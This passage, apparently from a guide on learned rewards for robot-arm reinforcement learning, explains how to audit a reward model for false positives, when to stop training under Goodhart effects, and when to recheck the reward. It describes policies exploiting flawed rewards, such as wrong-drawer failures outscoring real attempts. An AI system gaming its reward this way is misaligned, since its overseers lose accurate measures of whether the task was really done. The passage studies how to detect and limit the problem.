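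**Labeling the starting policy's attempts before training** lets the team run Luo and colleagues' check for failures that outscore the attempts they could replace. On videos from the real arm, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its attempts. That gap was a clear warning, even though only about 10 of the 120 attempts were wrong-drawer failures. The hand-made scenes belong at this stage too, because they can include failures that the starting policy never produces.

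**During training, it helps to label what the current policy does**, because errors measured on its own states need no correction by $C$. Asking about the highest-scoring images, as RAQ does, is the quickest way to find false positives, but it gives a biased estimate of how common they are, so it is worth labelling a few randomly chosen attempts as well. If 30 such attempts contain no error, the share of all attempts with an error is probably below 10%, which is reassuring but far from proof that the reward makes no errors.

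Training on a learned reward should stop when an independent measure of performance stops improving. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that optimising a flawed reward too far eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of their simulated experiments. They derive a stopping rule that requires a bound on the angle $\theta$ between the learned and true rewards, treated as lists of numbers with shaping removed. Training stops once the learned reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below $\sin\theta$ times its highest possible rate, which is half that rate if $\theta$ is 30 degrees. The rule prevented every such decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires knowing how often the policy visits each state, so on a real arm it is more practical to test saved versions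 of the policy at intervals.

The version with the highest success rate needs to be retested on new trials, because its score may be partly luck. If five versions all succeed half the time and each gets 20 trials, the best will appear to succeed about 63% of the time on average. Early stopping can't help with errors that grow from the start of training. Wrong-drawer failures, for example, were already rising at the first checkpoint Luo and colleagues tested.

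**A learned reward needs rechecking whenever the robot is likely to visit different states.** A new gripper, camera position or set of objects is an obvious reason to recheck, but given the glucose result, a new starting policy or a longer training run is just as good a reason. Even a small change can be enough. In the cube-stacking task, swapping the two cubes determined whether Robometer training made wrong stacks more common or eliminated them.
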